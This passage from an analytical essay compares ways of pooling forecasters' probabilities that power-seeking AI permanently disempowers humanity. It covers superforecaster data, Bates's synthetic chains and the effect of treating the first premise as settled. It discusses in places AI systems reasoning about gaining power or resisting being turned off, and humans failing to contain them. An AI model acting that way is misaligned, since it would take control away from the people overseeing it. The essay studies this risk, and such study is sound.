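| Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 0.007% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 98% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.80% |
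| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.38% |
| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% | 0.29% |
| Expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| Expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
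| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000009% | 0.00001% |
| Expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
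| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | "Less than 1%" | 0.01% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | none | 5% | "Less than .5%" | "<.5% or 5%" | "Well below .5%" | below 0.00004% |
| Non-expert 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | "20% or around 0%" | 0.0002% |

The superforecasters disagreed with one another about as widely as the twelve reviewers had. Two of them, Expert 8 and Non-expert 6, were certain that alignment would be much harder than misalignment. But Non-expert 6 was also certain that a trillion-dollar failure would follow, while Expert 8 put the chance at one in 100,000.

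On Catastrophe, eleven people thought it at least 75% likely that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and seven put it at 20% or less. The split partly followed expertise, with a median of 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the non-experts who gave a number. Expert 1 answered 0.1%, close to the answer that made Carlsmith suspect that Anonymous 2 had misread the question. If Expert 1 had answered 95%, their chain product would have been about 0.01%, nearly a thousand times higher.

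### Pooling the finals

Eighteen of the 21 gave a single number for the overall risk. Those numbers add up to 47.44%, so the arithmetic pool is 2.6%. The ninth and tenth lowest answers are 0.2% and 0.3%, so the median is 0.25%.

As with the twelve reviewers, a few high answers dominate the arithmetic pool. Five people's answers make up 94% of the total, and the pool is higher than 13 of the 18 answers. Without Expert 9 and Non-expert 6, the pool would fall by half, to 1.3%.

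Leaving out Expert 2's 0.0% barely changes the arithmetic pool, which rises to 2.8%, or the median, which rises to 0.3%. But a true zero would make the geometric-odds pool zero even if the other 17 forecasters had all said 99%. Without Expert 2, the remaining log odds average −6.38, and the geometric-odds pool is 0.17%.

Nobody is likely to mean a literal zero here. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor, so zero odds stay at zero whatever the evidence. Someone whose probability was truly zero would not believe the catastrophe was happening even while watching it. The published figure has one decimal place, so it could stand for anything below 0.05%.

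Expert 2's other answers suggest something far smaller than that. The Disempowerment answer is also 0.0%. If it stands for a number just under 0.05%, the chain product is at most

0.10 × 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000000015

or 0.0000015%, slightly below Expert 8's final.

| Expert 2's final taken as | Geometric-odds pool |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.17% |
| Just under 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.0000015% | 0.09% |
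| One in 10²⁵ | 0.01% |
| Exactly zero | 0% |

The rule therefore works with very small estimates, but not with a zero. Raising the three lowest answers to 0.001%, the same floor that left the two lowest of the twelve reviewers tied, gives a pooled estimate of 0.23%, almost the same as the median. This seems better than deleting Expert 2's answer, because it keeps a very sceptical answer in the pool without relying on exactly how sceptical it was.

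Without Expert 2, the geometric-odds pool is 0.06% for the AI experts and 0.55% for the non-experts. The arithmetic pools are in the opposite order, at 2.9% for all ten experts and 2.3% for the eight non-experts who gave numbers. The experts gave more extreme answers, including the highest and the four lowest.

### Answers that were not single numbers

Carlsmith made some small changes to the data after discussing them with Good Judgment. Expert 10 had answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The double entries distorted the spreadsheet's median, so Carlsmith averaged each pair.

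The original data gave Non-expert 8 a figure of 0.01% on several questions. Carlsmith replaced these figures with the verbal entries in the table because he thought they fit the written review better. The change was more faithful to the reviewer, but it removed a number from the calculation. If 0.01% had been kept as the reviewer's final estimate, the median would have been 0.2%, and the geometric mean of odds, still without Expert 2, would have given 0.14%.

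The other two final answers given in words are Non-expert 3's "less than 1%" and Non-expert 10's "20% or around 0%". We can include all three by trying a high and a low reading of each. The high readings are 1%, 0.5% and 20%, and the low readings are the forecasters' own chain products, using the ceiling for Non-expert 8. The arithmetic pool of all 21 forecasters then lies between 2.3% and 3.3%, and Non-expert 10's answer accounts for nearly all of the difference. The geometric-odds pool of the 20 forecasters other than Expert 2 lies between 0.07% and 0.25%.

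Averaging Non-expert 10's two answers, "around 0%" and 20%, as Carlsmith did with Expert 10's, would give about 10%. That would be a mistake unless the forecaster thought the two were equally likely to be right. The forecaster's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%" but doesn't explain the 20%.

### Finals far above the premises

Of the 18 forecasters who gave a numerical final estimate, 13 gave one that matches the product of their premise probabilities, apart from rounding. Non-expert 6's final estimate is somewhat lower than the product, and the other four are higher. Expert 4's has the largest gap in relative terms, at 5%, or about 700 times the 0.007% that the premises imply. Expert 9's 15% is 37 times the implied 0.41%.

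Kokotajlo's final estimate was also higher than the product of his answers, but only by half, and he had an argument for the difference. Distrust of multiplication could hardly explain the gap for Expert 4, whose answers to the first four premises alone multiply to 2.4%, so even certainty about Disempowerment and Catastrophe would leave the total below 5%. To reach 15%, Expert 9 would have needed about a 55% chance of passing the last two steps, but gave answers of 15% and 10%, which multiply to 1.5%.

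A simpler explanation is that these forecasters misread the last question. Experts 4 and 9 each gave the same final answer as they had for Disempowerment, and Non-expert 10 gave 20% both as a final answer and for Catastrophe. The first six questions each assumed the earlier premises, so a forecaster could easily have assumed them again in the seventh and given the risk in a world where things had already gone badly wrong. Three matches among round numbers prove little, and Expert 4 declined to make the written review public, but the matches do make these final answers doubtful as estimates of the total risk.

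Expert 10's final estimate of 0.1% is about 20 times the product of the published premise estimates. Averaging the two sets of answers explains only part of this gap, since a product of averages can be lower than an average of products. Even if one definition had produced the highest possible answer on every premise, the average of the two products would be only 0.03%.

Replacing only Expert 4's and Expert 9's final estimates with their chain products lowers the arithmetic mean from 2.6% to 1.5%, the median from 0.25% to 0.2%, and the geometric-odds pool from 0.17% to 0.09%. Two possible misreadings therefore account for over 40% of the mean. For the twelve reviewers, using chain products wherever possible changed the mean by only about a tenth.

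### Why the order of pooling matters again

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises in September 2022 multiply to 0.9%, more than three times their median final estimate. Like the earlier reviewers, the forecasters doubted different premises from one another, so 17 of the 20 who gave estimates for all six had individual products below 0.9%.

The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the averages, but in the other direction, as it did for the earlier reviewers. For the same 20 people, averaging the estimates for each premise and then multiplying those averages gives 0.9%, while multiplying each person's estimates and then averaging the products gives 1.5%.

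In May 2023 the gap reversed, and the median final estimate was higher than the product of the premise medians. The median final estimate had risen from 0.25% to 1%, while the product had fallen by about three quarters, to 0.2%.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Carlsmith's product so far | 2023 product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
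| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| *Stated final* | *5%* | *0.25%* | *1%* | | |

The mismatch in 2023 does not prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because a product of medians can also fall below the median of the products. Final estimates like Expert 4's would widen the gap. The 0.2% and 1% figures are both fair summaries of the same round of forecasts, but a reader who sees only one could be off by a factor of five.

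We also can't credit the changes to discussion alone, because new forecasters had joined and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two rounds. A fair test of discussion would compare the same people before and after they talked, and would include a similar group that saw the same news but didn't talk to one another.

### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

The superforecasters' 2023 medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises. Multiplied together, they give a 42% chance of a world with APS systems, strong incentives and a hard alignment problem, twice his 21%. The superforecasters thought a trillion-dollar failure in that world was less likely than he did, so the products of the first four premises are close, at 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith.

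Nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about whether people would contain dangerous AI systems after such a failure had already done enormous damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the failure would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and the superforecasters gave 5%. This eightfold gap is the largest on any premise. Soares had argued that Carlsmith's figure for this premise should be higher.

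The 40% for Catastrophe is stranger. In September 2022 nobody gave a number between 20% and 50%, so a median of 40% would have matched no one's estimate in that round. Carlsmith also regards the premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. Forecasters build their records on questions that events later settle, and no event would settle whether a future without human control was a tragedy. Someone might think such a future could still go well for people, or that the AI systems might create something valuable of their own.

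This is a good reason to defer less to the superforecasters on the last premise, but doing so closes only a small part of the gap with Carlsmith's estimate. Using his 95% for that premise raises the product of the 2023 medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his estimate. Keeping their 40% for that premise but using his figure for Disempowerment raises the product to 1.7%.

### The separate forecast to 2200

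The forecasters also answered questions about AGI that did not use the six premises. In May 2023 their median estimates were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of AGI would cause humanity's extinction or drastically curtail its potential by 2200.

Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of both, more than twice the 1% from the other questionnaire. The two results need not conflict, since the 6% covers another 130 years and doesn't require a trillion-dollar failure along the way. The outcome in that question also includes the harm, so respondents did not have to decide separately whether losing power would be bad. Because the deadlines differ, the higher number isn't reliable evidence that the six-step format lowers estimates.

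The forecasters gave 80% to APS systems by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. An APS system only has to excel at some powerful tasks, whereas AGI has to be good at much more. Carlsmith noted that the different thresholds make the two estimates technically consistent, but he wasn't sure they justify so large a gap. On these medians, if APS systems exist by 2070, there is at least a 50% chance that AGI does not. This may help explain the 5% for Disempowerment, if the forecasters were picturing dangerous but still limited systems.

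### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little in response. He had read the reviews and was not much persuaded by their arguments. He was also unsure how much to defer to the numbers alone, particularly on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so he had allowed for some of this disagreement.

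He saw a difficulty with relying on the written arguments, because two people can agree on every consideration and still weigh them differently. Good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations. If so, their estimates could contain information that is missing from their explanations.

His point about having expected the disagreement has a limit too, which he acknowledged. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, then lower ones must reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that he started at 10%, thought it 80% likely that they would come out lower than him, and would have moved to 14% if they had come out higher. His estimates after the two possible results must average 10%:

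10% = 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14%

So he should move down to 9%. The more strongly he expected lower numbers, the smaller the drop, but it cannot be zero.

Other projects had given him similar evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Domain experts gave 12%, and the groups still disagreed after exchanging arguments. One participant later objected that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their subgroup. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people who already disagreed. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned experts gave it 20%. Because the project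 set out to bring together people with opposing views, the 0.12% figure is a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believe.

Some people who follow AI closely would give all these numbers almost no weight, because superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus also recalled that many of the superforecasters they questioned barely knew the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. That criticism applies less to this group, who had just reviewed a long report on the subject. Defenders of the superforecasters reply that no one has a proven record of forecasting technology, regulation and society's response together, so someone who was right about benchmarks may still be wrong about an AI takeover.

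Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a June 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, their most common forecast of AI's importance was once "technology of the decade". By the eighth wave of the institute's survey, it was "technology of the century" among people who had also answered the first. This gives some support to the view that the earlier forecasts underrated AI's progress. But Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could regain control after a disaster, and a forecaster can expect AI to be far more important without changing their mind about that.

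## Drawing each premise from a different respondent

A synthetic chain takes each premise's probability from a randomly chosen respondent, so its figure for Timelines might come from Nanda and the one for Disempowerment from Thorstad. Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, built 5,000 such chains from the answers to his own survey. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, whereas pooling his respondents' answers to each premise and multiplying the results gave 18.7%. Most of the difference comes from his choice of average. The random drawing mainly removes high estimates, because it mixes the answers of people who are pessimistic about every premise with other people's answers.

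Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, wrote the essay for an FTX Future Fund contest with prizes for arguments that changed the Fund's mind about AI. The Fund estimated the risk at about 15%, assuming that someone builds AGI, and had said that a figure below 3% would be a major change.

### A method from the search for aliens

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the method in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) to ask why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. People usually use the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilisations. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins.

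In the simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. If the best guess for each is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of it having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because several factors are sometimes low together.

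For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues drew a value for each factor at random from published estimates, multiplied the seven factors, and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% were below one. Someone who takes this literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised if the galaxy is empty.

Bates thought that AI risk had the same structure, since people multiply several conditional probabilities and are very unsure about some of them.

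### The survey and the simulations

Bates recruited 42 people through LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone would invent AGI. He also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. The table shows the respondents' answers, pooled using the geometric mean of odds.

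| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
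| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

To pool the answers by the geometric mean of odds, Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. He left all other answers alone, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more confident than someone who wrote 100%.

The 5,000 synthetic chains had a geometric mean of odds equivalent to a 1.6% risk, and a simple mean of 9.65%. Slightly more than half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, while 7.6% of them gave a risk above 35%. Bates preferred to emphasise this spread over any single figure, and summarised it as meaning that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

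He repeated the exercise with only the 14 experts, then with the published answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers. For the second run, he assumed that AGI would arrive and multiplied the odds of the other answers by 1.5, which brought the total close to the Future Fund's estimate. He admitted that this adjustment had no theoretical basis. In both runs, about 35 to 40% of the chains were below 3%. He also ran the published answers without the adjustment, and again found far more low-risk chains than high-risk ones.

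Nine reviewers answered all six of Carlsmith's questions, so there are 9⁶ = 531,441 ways to pick one reviewer's answer to each question. Multiplying the six answers in each combination gives probabilities from one in 80 million to 54%, and about half are below 3%.

### What a low draw does to a chain

Bates explains his result by an asymmetry in multiplication. A low draw can sharply reduce the product, but no draw can raise it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Four draws of 60% and one of 10%, for example, multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

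Thorstad's very low answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment show how strong this effect can be. A chain with his figure for Alignment Difficulty cannot exceed 0.07%, even if every other premise takes the highest answer any of the nine reviewers gave. With his figure for Disempowerment, the limit is 0.29%.

Each of the two answers has a one-in-nine chance of being drawn, so the share of chains with at least one of them is

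1 − (8/9)² = 17/81 = 21%

Thorstad is only 11% of the panel, but one or both of his two lowest answers lower the estimates in 21% of the synthetic chains. They would affect fewer chains if they were always drawn together, as they appear in his own review.

Drawing each premise from a different respondent makes high estimates much rarer. Two of the nine reviewers (22%), Kokotajlo and Lifland, have chains that reach 30%. Only about 1.3% of the synthetic chains do, because reaching 30% takes six fairly high answers in a row. The share of low estimates changes much less. Four of the nine reviewers have chain products below 3%, which is close to the share among synthetic chains.

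### The average of all possible chains

Nobody needs a simulation to find the mean of the synthetic chains. Take two premises and n respondents, with xᵢ as person i's answer to the first and yⱼ as person j's answer to the second. There are n² equally likely pairs, and the mean of their products is

(1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼ = [(1/n) × Σᵢ xᵢ] × [(1/n) × Σⱼ yⱼ] = x̄ȳ

When each premise is drawn independently, the mean of the synthetic chains is the product of the six premise means, which is 5.6% for the nine reviewers. The reviewers' own chains average 11.2%. The difference comes from covariance among the reviewers' estimates for different premises, which independent draws remove.

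Because of this identity, high and low draws cancel exactly in the mean of the synthetic chains. If the answers to every premise average 60%, the chains average 4.7%, whether everyone said 60% or the answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Bates considers it a mistake to expect the draws to cancel. He is right about a typical chain, but the lopsidedness he describes does not change the mean.

One commenter on the essay worked out the identity and asked Bates to check it against his survey. Multiplying the simple averages gave 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%, and Bates attributed the difference to missing answers. The next table compares his survey with the nine reviewers' estimates.

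| | Survey, geometric odds | Survey, mean | Nine reviewers, geometric odds | Nine reviewers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool each premise, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Pool the synthetic chains | 1.6% | 9.65% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Pool each person's own chain | 2.3% | 17.3% | 1.3% | 11.2% |

Nearly all of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from pooling by geometric odds after multiplying instead of before. The respondents' own chains, without any random drawing, already have a geometric-odds pool of 2.3%. Bates presents the fall as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, but if he had used simple means throughout, the mean of the synthetic chains would have equaled the product of the pooled premises.

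Drawing each premise from a different respondent cuts the mean from 17.3% to 9.65% in the survey and by half among the reviewers. It hardly affects the geometric-odds pool, where covariance makes almost no difference.

### Are the answers to different premises unrelated?

The method works only if people's answers to one premise are uncorrelated with their answers to the others. Bates calls it "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gives the example of AGI built by copying a human brain in software. If that is the easiest route, AGI may be both more likely to arrive and easier to align, so a high draw for AGI arriving should go with a low draw for alignment being hard. He tried to build such correlations into the simulation, and concluded that someone better at statistics would have to do it.

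Even when reviewers give conditional probabilities, a random draw can combine answers from people who understood the earlier premises differently. Of the 531,441 ways to choose one of the nine reviewers for each of the six premises, only nine use the same reviewer throughout.

A commenter illustrated the effect with two imaginary people, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives 10% to each of six premises, and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, which average 47%. Drawing each premise at random from one of the two gives 64 possible chains, with a mean of 2.6%. In 50 of the 64, each person supplies between two and four of the answers. Those chains describe a world in which Aida is right about some premises and Bjorn about the rest. If the two disagree because one is much more pessimistic about AI in general, such a world is less likely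 than one in which one of them is right about nearly everything.

Bates called this the strongest argument against the method. He replied with a table of correlations from his survey, which showed more correlation than chance would produce, but he thought most of it involved the alignment question. He also pointed to a run in which he merged some premises, leaving four. That run had fewer extremely low chains, but the geometric-odds pool hardly changed. This is weak reassurance, because a geometric pool would hardly change even if the answers were strongly correlated.

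Another commenter suspected that a few optimists gave many of the low answers. Bates counted the answers below 10% and found that five respondents gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. He saw some sign of general optimism in this, but not enough to change his conclusion.

The clustering looks stronger than he allowed. Those ten people gave 19 low answers, out of roughly 250 answers from all 42 respondents. If low answers were scattered at random among the respondents, we would expect about 0.3 people to give three or more, but three people did. The numbers are small, but they fit the strong correlation between the nine reviewers' answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment.

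The best test came from a commenter who suggested comparing the synthetic chains with each respondent's own. If answers to different premises were unrelated, the two sets should look alike. The survey's 2.3% and 17.3% in the table come from this comparison. Bates concluded that related answers might be lowering his result by about half, which he thought acceptable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for estimating the rough size of the risk, but half is a large error in a contest about whether the Fund should move from 15%. The error also always lowers the mean when respondents who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the rest.

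The result also depended heavily on the most extreme answers. When Bates followed a commenter's suggestion and removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric-odds pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He accepted this sensitivity as an important limitation he had overlooked. After the trimming, only the answers about disempowerment still differed by a factor of ten or more.

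Assuming independence causes a similar problem in models that start from humanity's defences. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which catastrophe requires several layers of protection to fail, and points out that adding layers helps only if they fail independently. If one layer fails whenever another does, a model with four layers may effectively have two. If each layer has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8% with four independent layers and 9% with two.

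### Possible worlds or disagreement

Bates describes his chains as worlds we might live in, some with a low risk and some with a high one. In the comments he defended this with an analogy. An estate agent says that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and the others have a 1% chance. The owner's best estimate may still be 10%, but no house has that risk. It is worth finding out who did the wiring, because someone in one of Smith's houses should rewire it or move, while anyone else can ignore the warning.

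Bates similarly wanted funders to prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and to spend much more on finding out which one we are in. He thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

That advice is sensible if the chains correspond to real alternatives. In the story, the builder knows a fact that divides the houses into two groups, but the survey provides no such fact. It records how much 42 people disagree, and they could disagree a lot or a little however the risk is spread across possible worlds.

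One commenter illustrated this with two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and cannot tell which. Bates's method treats their answers as identical. If every respondent were like the second, the survey would show no spread, even though each of them believes the world is either very safe or very dangerous.

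Another commenter noted that a 10% risk can be divided in many ways, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. Which division is useful depends on what people can still influence. If experts disagree about alignment because nobody knows how hard the problem is, more safety work may not change which world we are in. If they disagree about how many careless companies will be able to build AGI, policy could change that. The survey answers do not distinguish between these cases.

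Taking the worlds literally would also rule out Bates's headline figure. He gives a 7.6% chance to worlds where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least

0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%

to the total, which is already more than 1.6%. If each chain describes a possible world and all are equally likely, the overall probability has to be their mean, 9.65%. Bates preferred geometric odds but did not insist on them, and the case for using that rule on people's opinions is a separate matter.

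The comparison with aliens fails for a related reason. In the example with nine factors, the expected number of stars with intelligent life is 100 whether or not the factors are uncertain. Uncertainty changes the chance of finding none, which depends on how the possible numbers are spread around 100, so Sandberg and colleagues needed the whole distribution. Carlsmith asks about a single event on a single planet. The probability of that event is the mean of its probabilities across the possible worlds, so Carlsmith's reviewers don't need to know how widely those probabilities are spread.

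Even with the right average, the result would still have the limits of Carlsmith's premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) builds a model on those premises. People who discussed that model with Martin and colleagues thought that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, because it gives humanity many separate chances to escape. They preferred to balance it with a structure in which survival needs many things to go right, since using only the second structure would be equally one-sided. Drawing answers at random cannot correct this bias, because every synthetic chain has the same six steps.

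In a later online discussion, a defender of geometric odds thought that Bates had chosen a reasonable average but had wrongly treated each person's answers as independent. The commenter would have pooled the respondents' overall estimates instead. One way to get those estimates is to multiply each respondent's own answers. Pooling the products with Bates's average gives the 2.3% in the table, still below the Future Fund's 3% mark. The simple mean of the products is 17.3%, slightly above the Fund's starting estimate.

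## The pools if the first premise is taken as settled

The first premise, Timelines, is that APS systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070. The reviewers' probabilities for it ranged from Wallace's 10% to Anonymous 2's "above 99%". Treating the premise as certain raises the twelve reviewers' pooled final probability from 16.8% to 23.6% with the arithmetic rule, from 2.75% to 10.1% with the median, and from 1.3% to 2.8% with geometric odds. Carlsmith's own estimate rises from about 5% to about 8%.

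### How close AI is to the definition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of 2021 lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. He listed a few outside forecasts next to his 65%. A model by Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolates from the human brain and from trends in machine learning, put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median forecast of 2038 for the first AGI. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than 65%, but anything under 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident", and Wallace's answer is exactly 10%.

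Agentic planning is now the easiest of the three conditions to meet. Carlsmith doesn't require a system to have lasting goals. A system can qualify even if it plans only when somebody gives it a task, or if it consists of many parts that don't plan individually. He counted the game-playing program MuZero and some self-driving cars as meeting the condition. An AI agent that divides a software job into steps, writes the code and tests it clearly meets it too.

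For strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether a system could say, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off. Language models can do this now, but the system must also use that knowledge when it plans, which is harder to observe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this condition with situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know that much without working out what it would gain from power, so evidence of situational awareness only partly supports Carlsmith's condition.

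Advanced capability is the least clear, because Carlsmith left the threshold vague. A system must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, and it should be able to automate those tasks almost completely. AI probably already beats the best humans at some kinds of research, but it can't yet automate even programming almost completely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to about a twentyfold speed-up.

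Three months later, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All six authors now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

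These forecasts could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. One of their simpler extrapolations, based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028 instead.

On a strict reading, Timelines is close to being met but probably isn't yet. The premise allows until 2070, though, so a delay of ten or twenty years would make no difference. Treating it as certain still overstates the case a little. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, although he has since shortened his forecasts. A reader who prefers to give the premise 95% can multiply the arithmetic pool by 0.95, which lowers it from 23.6% to 22.4%.

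### Dividing each reviewer's estimate

The form asked reviewers for the probability of catastrophe in cases where all six premises hold. The probability given Timelines is therefore

P(catastrophe | Timelines) = stated final / P(Timelines)

For Tarsney, this is 3.5% / 55% = 6.4%. The table shows the result for each reviewer, and its last column gives the weight each has if we pool first and divide afterwards.

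| Reviewer | Timelines | Stated final | Final if Timelines is certain | Weight if pooled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90.6% | 11.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84.4% | 10.3% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46.2% | 8.7% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% | 1.3% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% | 10.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2.2% | 12.0% |
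| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Anonymous 2 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 13.2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 10.0% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 5% | 8% | |

Wallace's estimate rises tenfold, the largest relative increase. Kokotajlo's rises slightly more in percentage points, 19 compared with Wallace's 18. Thorstad's rises by only a third because he already thought APS systems were likely, and it remains negligible because he doubted almost all the later premises.

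The change in Wallace's estimate also causes most of the rise in the median. His estimate moves from joint seventh place to fourth, so the median now falls between Tarsney's estimate and Nanda's. If his estimate had stayed at 2%, the median would have been 4.3% instead of 10.1%. The change accounts for about a quarter of the rise in the log-odds total as well.

The arithmetic pool is now about eight times the geometric-odds pool, down from thirteen. The division removes the reviewers' disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive, but most of their disagreement was about what would happen after that.

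The same is true of the superforecasters. Dividing their 18 final numerical estimates from September 2022 in this way raises the arithmetic pool from 2.6% to 3.5% and the median from 0.25% to 0.8%. Without Expert 2's zero, the geometric-odds pool rises from 0.17% to 0.35%. Someone who shares their view of the later premises can accept that APS systems are nearly here and still put the risk below 1%.

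### Pooling first and dividing afterwards

We could instead pool the twelve finals, pool the twelve Timelines answers, and divide one pool by the other. The average final is 16.8% and the average for Timelines is 62.6%, so the arithmetic result is

16.8% / 62.6% = 26.8%

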